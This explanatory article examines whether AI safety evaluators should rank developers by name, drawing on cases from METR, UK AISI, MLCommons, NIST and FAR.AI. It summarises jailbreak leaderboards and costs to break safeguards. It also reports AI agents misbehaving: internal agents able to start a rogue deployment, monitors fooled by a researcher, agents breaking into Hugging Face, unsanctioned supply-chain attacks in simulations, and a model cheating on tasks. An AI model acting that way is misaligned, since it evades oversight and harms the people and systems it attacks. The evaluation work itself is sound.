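# Confidentiality and developer participation in comparative AI safety evaluations

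## What a promise not to rank covers

A comparative safety evaluation tests several developers' AI systems, or their internal safety practices, by the same method so that readers can compare the results. It might measure how often a chatbot complies with dangerous requests, how much work an attacker needs to get past its safeguards, or how closely a company monitors the AI agents its staff use. Evaluators often need a developer's cooperation to run such a test, and some offer confidentiality to get it. One such offer is the no-ranking promise, in which the evaluator agrees not to publish results in a form that lets the public rank the participants by name.

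Nonprofits, government institutes and industry consortia all run evaluations of this kind, but they differ a good deal in what they publish. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked their safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, studied more than 30 systems in its first two years. It pooled the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) and stated that its aim was to "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades each system by name in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Developers sit on the benchmark's working group, whose member list in MLCommons' *The Widening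 Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* includes Amazon and Anthropic.

### Why evaluators need consent

Anyone with an account can test a released model. The developer sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send prompts to the model and receive its answers. The terms of use may forbid more aggressive testing, but testers don't have to ask the developer whether it wants to take part in a comparison.

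Outsiders cannot examine much of what matters for safety through that channel. They need a developer's permission to test its internal models, which it uses but has not released. They also need permission to see a model's raw reasoning (the working text it produces before it answers, also called its chain of thought) and how a company monitors its own AI agents. The nonprofit evaluator METR saw all of these at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* because the companies agreed to share them.

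Even when a model is on public sale, evaluators can test it better with the developer's consent. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks for a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and regular technical talks with the company's own testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also works by agreement with developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

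Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that as long as external evaluation rests on voluntary agreements, a developer that dislikes the terms can "simply walk away without repercussion". This leaves the evaluator with little bargaining power, and a promise about publication is one of the easier concessions it can make.

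### What stays secret, from whom and for how long

An evaluator can keep at least five things confidential: whom it invited, who took part, each participant's score, the order of the scores, and the underlying evidence, such as transcripts and company documents. Any of these can become public while the others stay confidential.

When an evaluator names only the developers that took part, the public can't tell which of the others declined and which were never invited. Naming every developer it invited would show who declined. Some evaluators also let developers withdraw before publication without telling the public, so even the list of participants may omit some that were tested.

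METR keeps a developer's participation secret during testing. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on a project know which developer supplied an unreleased model, and among themselves they refer to both the model and its developer by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The policy also counts it as a slip to confirm that METR does *not* have access to something, because people can use denials to narrow down what it does have.

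De-identified results are scores published with the names removed. UK AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, released its first findings this way in 2024, labelling five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). A participant may also hold a redaction right, which lets it remove non-public information from the published text.

Read literally, a promise not to rank only bars an evaluator from listing companies in order of performance. To be effective, it must also bar publishing scores with company names, because readers could sort the scores themselves. It does not have to cover which companies were invited or took part, so an evaluator could keep the promise and still name every company that refused.

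Evaluators decide separately who may see the results. A company may mind a competitor seeing a bad score more than a regulator seeing it, and may feel differently again about the public. Before its trends report, UK AISI shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, so confidentiality meant keeping them from the public but not from the state. Private feedback is narrower, since only the participant receives its results, often with its position among unnamed peers.

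Confidentiality can be permanent, or it can be an embargo that ends on a fixed date or at a fixed event, such as a model's release. An evaluator can also change its practice. UK AISI once used colours in place of model names, but by spring 2026 it was naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the title of a post about that model's hacking abilities.

### Five developers, five ways to publish

Suppose five developers take the same test, on which 100 is the safest possible score. Ash scores 90, Birch 80, Cedar 70, Dogwood 50 and Elm 20. Elm is a laggard, meaning its safety results are clearly worse than its peers'. Each company always learns its own score, and the evaluator tells the regulator nothing privately. The named bands in the table are high (70 and above), middle (40 to 69) and low (under 40).

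| The evaluator publishes | A buyer learns | A regulator learns | Elm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named scores | Which product is safest, which is worst, and by how much | Which company to question first | That it came last by 30 points, and that its customers know |
| Named bands | To avoid Elm and be wary of Dogwood, but nothing that separates Ash from Cedar | Which company to question first, but not how bad its result was | That it sits alone in the lowest band, in public view |
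| De-identified scores | That one of the five products is far behind, but not which | That a laggard exists, which it must find by other means | That it came last by 30 points, and that its customers cannot tell |
| The industry average (62) | Almost nothing about any one product | The general level, but not whether anyone is far below it | That it is 42 points under the average |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Its own score, and its position if the evaluator adds that |

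Elm learns as much about its own standing from the de-identified list as from the named one, but with the named list, others can also see Elm's standing. Most of the argument is about whether letting others see a weak company's standing pushes it to improve or keeps it from taking the test at all.

A regulator who sees only the average of 62 cannot tell an industry that includes Elm, which scored 20, from a safe and uniform one in which all five companies scored 62. Elm can infer more because it knows its own score. Its four peers must have scored 290 points between them, so one of them could have scored below 20 only if the other three averaged above 90. Elm can therefore be fairly sure that it came last.

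Averages and de-identified lists also describe only the companies that took part. If Elm declines, the average rises from 62 to 72.5 and the industry looks safer, though no product has changed. Selective participation, where the companies that agree to named publication differ in quality from those that decline, can distort a named table just as easily.

Coarse grades report results in a few broad bands instead of exact scores. The grouping depends heavily on where the evaluator draws the lines. A pass mark of 50 puts Dogwood in the same band as Ash, while a pass mark of 60 puts it with Elm. The MLCommons benchmark uses five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on how many of a system's responses break the rules compared with a reference system. "Good" runs from half the reference rate to one and a half times that rate, so two systems can share the grade although one breaks the rules three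 times as often as the other. Of the 15 systems on MLCommons' list, most of them from 2024, eight were Good and one was Poor. Named grades like these still break a strict no-ranking promise whenever participants land in different bands.

Readers can sometimes work out who earned which score in de-identified results. If Ash, Birch and Cedar advertise their scores, a buyer knows that the 50 and the 20 belong to the other two, and the chance of guessing which score is Elm's rises from one in five to one in two. In the full version of this process, which economists call unraveling, good performers disclose, outsiders read silence as a bad sign, and eventually all but the worst disclose.

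Evaluators may withhold names for reasons other than a bargain over access. MLCommons de-identified the results in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which tests how well systems' safeguards hold up when users try to get around them, although the systems were publicly available. It labels that version a draft and cites its policy for benchmarks in development, so the more likely reason is that the test was not yet mature. An industry-wide result can also be more informative than an average. MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models in its jailbreak testing scored as well under attack as in ordinary use, so a buyer learns something about every model tested even though none is named.

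### Secret results and secret questions

People also use "confidential evaluation" to mean keeping the test questions and the model itself secret. In Bucknall and colleagues' formal definition, a privacy problem arises when the evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private.

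Bucknall and colleagues list the information that model owners and evaluators each want to keep private. Owners want to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its architecture, its training data and the details of its safeguards, nearly all of which evaluators can use. Evaluators want to protect their questions and scoring methods, because a developer that has seen the test can train for it, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from cues such as steering-wheel position and changed the car's behaviour. But owners also want assurance that testers are staying within agreed bounds, and the simplest way to get it is to watch them work. A developer can do this when the test runs through its own API, and the evaluator has only the developer's word that it keeps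 no record. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that existing arrangements protect developers far better than they protect evaluators. Their list of private information does not include the model's score.

In 2026, Google DeepMind and four partner organisations tried out a technical way to protect confidentiality. The evaluator could not see the weights of a Gemini model, and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The tests ran inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory so that even the cloud company operating the machine cannot read it.

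*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks this against the software it expects. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts. Either side may redact parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve the computation, the enclave runs it and releases the result.

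OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the coordinating software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and a few rows of a biology data set.

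Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the new protection. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI accepted, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to a degree. But the pilot largely solved the problem Bucknall and colleagues posed, at least for a test of this type on a fairly small model.

The procedure did not settle what to disclose about the results, or to whom. The parties decide between themselves whether one or both of them receive the result, and Trask and colleagues published no score for the Gemini model. Only one developer was involved, so there was nothing to rank. With five developers, someone would have to choose a publication rule, and the same technique could carry out any rule they chose. Trask and colleagues illustrate the technique with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who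 want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. In that example, the enclave releases the order and hides the balances. It could as easily release five developers' scores without names, or send Elm's result to Elm alone.

### The dispute

People disagree about whether a no-ranking promise brings in developers who would otherwise refuse, or mainly shields the weakest of them from scrutiny. Defenders of the promise see confidentiality as a condition of access, and think a private look at an internal model is worth more than a public table of released ones. Advocates of named results reply that buyers and regulators cannot act on a danger without knowing which company is responsible, and that a developer that lags behind has little reason to improve if nobody can identify it. Others object to exchanging confidentiality for access at all, and want testing that does not depend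 on the developer's consent, through either public access or legal powers. A fourth group would keep the names confidential only for a limited time, so that developers can fix what the test found before the public learns who they are.

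## The view that confidentiality is the price of access

The case for the no-ranking promise rests on four premises:

1. The evidence that matters most for safety is inside the companies.
2. The companies can refuse to share it.
3. They are more likely to refuse if the evaluator is going to compare them by name.
4. A finding about the whole industry that ranks nobody is worth more than no finding.

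If all of these are true, an evaluator should give up the ranking in exchange for access. METR did roughly this in early 2026.

### METR's pilot

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside the leading developers could get out of control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. Unlike most evaluators, which look at a single model around its release, METR assessed each company as a whole, so it can repeat the exercise at regular intervals.

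The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each participant. The participants then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

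The companies had two main protections. First, they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged, subjectively by its own account, that the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It adds that the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that the text does not mark these removals. Second, the companies could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before they approved non-public information for the report. Four companies stayed to the end, and the public cannot know whether any others took part and left.

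The companies had no veto over publication. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for a company's approval. This time METR sent the participants a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR also says it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It lists this as its own judgment call, not as a right of the companies, so it may have been editorial restraint, which is weaker than a promise not to rank the companies. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes these choices, and the silent exit, to its need for good working relationships with the companies. METR concedes that it did not design the pilot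 to provide robust accountability, and it has since set out new principles for working with AI companies.

### Evidence that only companies hold

The pilot is good evidence for the first premise. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. A member of Anthropic's staff initiated a related project that nobody could have run from a customer account. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would almost certainly have caught the researcher if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

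Some of the important evidence, however, is available outside the companies. METR combined what the companies gave it with tests of public models and with system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's capabilities and risks. The public mostly encounters AI through released products, which outsiders can test and rank, as FAR.AI did with four leading models. The premise is therefore strong for risks that arise inside a company and much weaker for the safeguards on a chatbot that anyone can buy. An evaluator that offers confidentiality for an ordinary test of a released product may be offering it in exchange for access it already has.

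### The power to refuse

Companies may refuse an evaluation because it takes up staff time, may leak secrets, and may produce embarrassing results. METR thanked employees at each company for putting substantial effort into a process that had no template. METR also relies on the companies for access and tokens (free use of their models) in its other research, so offending a company with one publication could harm its later work.

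Refusing can also hurt a developer, at least when the refusal is public. If three of four leading developers gave METR access and the fourth declined, journalists, regulators and the fourth company's own staff might want to know why. Silent exit removes that pressure. An evaluator that offers it because companies might refuse therefore makes refusing easier, which weakens its own position in the next negotiation.

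Companies' demands can also change. All four participants accepted a public report that they had no right to approve, although METR had agreed to company approval in earlier work. An evaluator that assumes companies will always repeat past demands may concede more than it has to.

### The cost of a named comparison

A ranking puts some company last even if every participant is reasonably safe. The gap between the bottom two may be mostly noise, but a rival's sales team can still quote it. A company that agrees to a named comparison before it knows its score takes that risk, and its lawyers may well advise against it.

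NIST has applied similar reasoning for decades. Its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, gives research groups the same documents and queries, and scores how well their search software finds the relevant material. Every participating organisation signs NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which bars it from advertising its results, issuing national press releases about them, or comparing itself with other named teams on individual tests. NIST explains in the agreement that partial or wrong accounts of the results might hurt TREC's good name or a team's, and "could discourage participation in future conferences".

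TREC doesn't keep the scores secret, though. NIST ranks the submissions and, after an embargo, releases the results with the teams' papers, but its *TREC Lingo* says there is no such thing as winning. NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* gives another reason for the restrictions. A company may enter a research prototype, or deliberately degrade one part of its system to study another, so buyers can't learn much about its products from its score.

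NIST protects participants more in its speaker-recognition evaluations, which test whether software can tell if a particular person is speaking in a recording. Under the rules for the 2024 round, NIST leaves participants' names out of its own charts (NIST, 2024). Participants may publish their own results and identify themselves in the charts. They need written consent to identify anyone else or to compare themselves publicly with a named participant, and they may not advertise their standing. NIST bars participants who break these rules from future evaluations.

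Many organisations have taken part on these terms. TREC grew from 25 groups at the start to 66 in 1999 (Voorhees and Harman, *The Eighth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-8)*) and 93 after 11 years (Harman, *The Development and Evolution of TREC and DUC*). NIST's 2019 speaker-recognition challenge drew 67 organisations (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, *NIST 2020 CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge Evaluation Plan*). But participants also got data, scoring and access to their peers' methods, which may have attracted them more than the publicity rules did. They ran their own software and sent NIST the output, so they didn't open up their internal systems or documents. The 2020 challenge also had a public leaderboard, which listed some teams under codes such as TEAM-QLSB-38 and others under short names, so the precedent supports a ban on boasting better than it supports secrecy.

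The main objection to the premise is that a company that expects to come first can gain from a named comparison. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) argue in *AILuminate Security* that companies with strong defences currently have no good way to show customers that their defences are better, and so have little incentive to keep improving. A promise of confidentiality matters most to companies that expect to do badly. Defenders can reply that evaluators most need access to these companies, but these are also the companies that buyers and regulators most need to identify.

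### Named grades and unnamed ones at MLCommons

MLCommons launched AILuminate v1.0, which grades named chat models, in December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how MLCommons chose the systems. It included the four companies of greatest public interest, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gave priority to Mistral for a planned French version. Companies that sponsored the work had the option of being included. The paper mentions no such option for the other companies.

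On its list, MLCommons rated two Claude models, Google's Gemma 2 and one of Microsoft's Phi models Very Good. It rated GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 Good. Two Mistral models were rated Fair, but rose to Good when testers added a moderation filter to their output. Only OLMo was rated Poor. It is an older model from a nonprofit, and MLCommons included it as a control to show how difficult the test was.

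Employees of Google and Meta helped write the benchmark's paper, and its acknowledgments include a contributor from OpenAI. So people at several large developers worked on a test that publicly graded their employers' products. This is only weak evidence against the idea that naming developers always drives them away, because the products were already on sale, the grades were coarse, and no large company finished in the bottom band. MLCommons also has a different policy from NIST on advertising. It lets developers advertise their results if the advertised system matches the one it tested, and it can permanently ban those who break its rules.

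MLCommons left the names of the systems it tested out of its v0.5 jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel and colleagues explain that its policy for benchmarks in development is to test only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and to report the results anonymously. Of the 39 text systems tested, 35 received a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two. Of those six, five fell from Good to Poor and one from Very Good to Fair.

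The models were already public, so the anonymity cannhave secured access to them. The results were also too unreliable to publish with names. The team picked from a list of the top 100 open models, skipped any that failed to run, and did not spend time checking that the rest operated correctly in the test. MLCommons puts the automated judge's false-safe rate (harmful answers passed) at 17.1% and its false-unsafe rate (harmless answers failed) at 29.7%. A company could fairly have complained if MLCommons had named it on that evidence. MLCommons planned a leaderboard with names for version 1.0, due in early 2026, but in June 2026 it still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a v0.5 draft.

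### How much an unranked finding is worth

The fourth premise is easiest to defend when every company has the same problem. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) published colour-coded results from tests it had run on five public models the month before, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It tested the safeguards of four of them. Under AISI's own fairly basic attacks, all four complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. A regulator could conclude that safeguards at the time were weak across the industry, and knowing the models' names would have added little.

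Other results from the same exercise varied between models. Most of the four rarely complied with harmful questions when no attack was used, but the Green model complied with up to 28% of those in AISI's private set. A business choosing a chatbot would have wanted to know which model Green was. AISI shared detailed findings about each model with its developer, so Green's developer could act on them, but its customers had no way to do so.

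UK AISI still pooled its results in December 2025 but has named individual models in 2026. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which tamper with software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This comparison was unflattering, but it covered only OpenAI's own models. An evaluator can use such comparisons to inform customers about a model without ranking its developer against competitors.

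Critics also argue that evaluators have options besides an unranked finding and no finding. If two of four companies would accept a named comparison, the evaluator could publish one covering just those two. Including all four companies helps in learning whether rogue deployments are possible anywhere in the industry, but two named results may be more useful than four anonymous ones to a buyer deciding whose product is safe.

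### Anonymity in a small group

Removing a company's name protects it only if several others could plausibly have produced the same result. If NIST had published unnamed scores for all 67 organisations in its 2019 challenge, an outsider guessing at random which one came last would have had a one in 67 chance of being right. With METR's four participants, the chance would be one in four, even without other information.

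Participants can further narrow down which score belongs to which company. There are 24 ways to match four names to four different scores. A company that recognises its own score is left with six possibilities, and two companies that tell each other their scores are left with two. Under a rule like NIST's, which lets participants identify themselves, three companies could reveal the fourth's score by publishing their own.

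An evaluator's labels can also reveal which company made a model. AISI used the same colours throughout its May 2024 results, so readers could build a profile of each model. Green was the most compliant model when nobody attacked it. It finished fewer than 10% of the short tasks that AISI set for AI agents, while Purple and Blue finished between 20% and 40%, and it did slightly worse than human experts on chemistry and biology questions. Some of the tests were public, including 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students and HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Anyone with access to the leading models could have run those tests and looked for a model that matched one of the profiles.

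The match would have been imperfect because AISI used its own software around the models. Tech.eu noted at the time that it was also unclear whether AISI had tested the latest versions. Even so, only a few major developers were plausible candidates.

An evaluator can make identification harder by changing the labels from test to test or by publishing less detail. The fewer companies there are, the more detail it has to withhold from readers, and there are very few frontier developers. One unusual fact about how a company monitors its agents may be enough to identify it.

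Defenders can answer that the promise doesn't have to stop a determined analyst from identifying the companies. A company may most fear an official table that a newspaper can reprint, and METR's statement that it tried not to invite "salient" comparisons fits that concern. A specialist's guess probably does much less commercial damage. This is a reasonable defence of imperfect anonymity, but it means that rivals and experts may work out which company is behind while ordinary customers don't.

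### Whether the promise brought anyone in

To show that confidentiality secured access, an evaluator would need to know what the same developers would have done without it. None of these cases provides that comparison. AISI and MLCommons tested models that were already public, so developers could not have prevented the tests by refusing to take part. AISI may have referred to models by colour to keep developers' goodwill for later tests of unreleased models, but it gave no reason when it published the results. Participation in NIST's evaluations grew under its restrictions, but might also have grown without them.

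METR's pilot is the only one of these cases in which access clearly depended on consent, and even there the effect of avoiding comparisons is hard to isolate because METR also offered redaction rights and silent exit. Silent exit alone might have been enough to persuade companies to take part, since under the process METR describes, a company could apparently read its private report before deciding whether to stay. The companies may also have had their own reasons to participate, such as to learn about their weaknesses or to look responsible.

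The four companies took part in METR's work without a veto over the public report, so at least one protection that companies used to have turned out to be unnecessary, and the restraint about comparisons might be unnecessary too. On the other hand, METR named Anthropic when it published the weaknesses it had found in the company's monitoring, in a project that began with one of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic evidently could tolerate criticism when no rival appeared beside it. This fits the view that companies mind comparison more than bad news, although Anthropic is only one company, and it volunteered.

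An evaluator could test the claim directly by inviting every developer on named terms, recording which ones refused, and then offering confidentiality only to them. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The case for promising confidentiality would be much weaker if METR proposed named comparisons and all four companies returned, and stronger if one of them dropped out. The public could learn the result only if METR disclosed who had refused or withdrawn, which the silent-exit term was meant to prevent.

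## The view that results should carry names

A developer that receives a bad score in private can fix the problem or ignore it, and outsiders can't tell which it has done. FAR.AI finds jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and reports them to the developers concerned. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that one developer treated a serious jailbreak as "P0", meaning top priority. He said another, shown the same kind of result, replied that it was not on the company's roadmap.

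People who want named results think somebody else should be able to act when the developer doesn't, which requires knowing whose result it is. A customer could then switch products, a regulator could demand an explanation, and the company's own staff could ask why a competitor solved the problem first.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a broader case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for an evaluator to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could decide for themselves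 what the evidence meant.

Cotra expects three benefits. The first is that companies would learn from each other. Before an industry can agree on a safety standard, each company has to know what the others do in enough detail to try it on its own systems. Sharing that detail privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward, so researchers at AI companies read each other's public reports, which usually leave out the practical details they need. The companies could in theory set up a private exchange, but Cotra says that people have tried this and that it is very difficult.

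Gleave's experience supports the remark. At a workshop FAR.AI ran, someone proposed that developers tell each other before training models that reason in a form people can't read. They would have disclosed only that they were doing it, not how. The Cognitive Revolution reports that people worried about leaking intellectual property resisted even this.

The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies, who now know too little about what happens inside, could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company employees when AI development speeds up, so Cotra thinks they would weigh safety against speed differently.

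The third argument is that people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator visits a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or whether the company chose a friendly evaluator.

None of this requires ranking the companies. Cotra also helped lead METR's study of four companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, and that study avoided inviting comparisons. Competitors can learn a lot from a detailed account of how one company monitors its agents, even without scores for other companies. But an evaluator that promised to hide the company's name would have to cut much of the detail that makes such an account useful.

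Publishing named results is difficult because companies control the evidence about their internal models. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some of it to protect intellectual property, but she cites METR's August 2026 report as an example of what they can still publish. The report covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR explained its methods but withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The report shows that an evaluator can publish detailed, named findings about a company's internal systems. But it covered only one company, after a break-in that was already news, so it doesn't show that several companies would open their systems for a named comparison.

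### Four models and one test

FAR.AI didn't need anyone's permission to test the models on its leaderboard, because all four were already on sale. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 attacks, largely from public sources. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The team used the attacks to request help with biological weapons, chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

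Two rounds of screening on smaller samples removed most of the failures. The team then tested the remaining attacks on 72 harmful requests in the relevant area. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got substantial help with at least three-quarters of them. The team used the results to estimate what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one such jailbreak by random search.

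| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The team found no universal jailbreak in either of the two strongest models, so the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. That bound is about 240 times the figure for Grok and 50 times that for Gemini.

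The conditions differed slightly between models. The team let Claude and GPT write answers of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), but capped Grok at 30,000 and Gemini at 8,192. A lower cap could only have made a harmful answer less complete, so it can't explain why Gemini did badly. The automated judge was fairly reliable at not overcounting successful attacks, the error that matters most to a company facing public criticism. On 600 answers that people had labelled, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 29.7% for MLCommons' unnamed jailbreak benchmark. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, so the true counts may be higher.

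The companies' public responses didn't dispute the numbers. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told a reporter that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

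FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. To meet it, a model must reliably resist a list of common attacks that seek help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several frontier developers have described publicly and already use. A model that meets it isn't necessarily secure, but a developer whose model fails can hardly argue that the task is impossible when two competitors have managed it. Governments could also make the standard a condition of buying a model.

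### Why the weakest model matters

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole industry depends heavily on the weakest frontier models available to attackers, because someone refused by one model can try another. An average hides the lowest cost of breaking a model, which is the figure that matters to an attacker. If each of the two strongest models is taken to cost $14,000 to break, the average for all four is about $7,100, but an attacker needs only $58 to break the weakest. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Claude, the average would rise to about $10,600 and the attacker would still need only $58.

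This argument supports only publishing the lowest score, which an evaluator could do without naming the developer. Naming the developer helps when it already knows about the weakness and has decided not to fix it, as in Gleave's account, because customers and regulators can then put pressure on the company.

Without names, results also give buyers little help in choosing a model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of UK AISI compared models by how long the institute took to break their safeguards. It took 10 minutes for one unnamed model and seven hours for another released six months later. Buyers can't rely on capability instead, because Davies found that it explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

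The weakest-model argument is also awkward for FAR.AI's own ranking, which left out open-weight models. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tries to break each leading open-weight model when it comes out and has always succeeded within a few hours. FAR.AI plans to add these models to the ranking once it has worked out a fair standard. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they also did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

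An attacker who can download an open-weight model doesn't need Grok or Gemini unless the task is beyond what open-weight models can do. Gleave himself expects misuse to move to open-weight models if every American developer adopts the best available safeguards. Pressure on commercial developers with weaker safeguards is still useful while their products are more capable than open-weight models, but it can't raise the minimum level of safeguards across the whole market.

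### What buyers can learn from a score

A single rank can mislead a buyer even when the test is sound. Using expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 came last overall. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. FAR.AI tested whether criminals could misuse a model, which mainly concerns the public, while a bank choosing an assistant for its customers may care more about whether the assistant leaks their data.

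*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index to help users choose between models. The index combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. It deliberately omits bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context. Artificial Analysis states these limits, but a hurried buyer may see only the words "Safety Index" and a number. Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models without safety filters and proprietary models as their developers serve them, so a business that adds its own filters might get better results than the index suggests.

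Publishing separate scores for separate dangers reduces the problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 named models. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Gemini model also cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, compared with 0.8% for Astra. These models are newer and the test is different, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Google has been catching up since July.

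Names also let outsiders follow a developer over time. In 2025 FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of extreme and harmful views when asked. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, newer models from all three companies made far fewer such attempts. A later retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had continued to improve, with attempt rates below 10%, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Without the names, the public would not know that Google's model had got worse.

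A rise in the rankings is harder to interpret. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own leaderboard, in line with FAR.AI's result. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* had Grok 4.7 High in third place. Grok's developer may have strengthened its safeguards or may only have learned to do well on the test.

### Whether names help attackers

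Attackers can also use a ranking of safeguards to find the weakest model. Advocates of naming can't easily dismiss this objection, because their argument about the weakest model depends on attackers comparing models. Their best reply is that attackers can find the weak models anyway by trying them, which FAR.AI estimates would cost less than $300. FAR.AI also left operational details out of the public report. It gave frontier companies an unredacted copy before release so that they could correct errors and improve their defences, and it offers that copy on request to governments, safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers.

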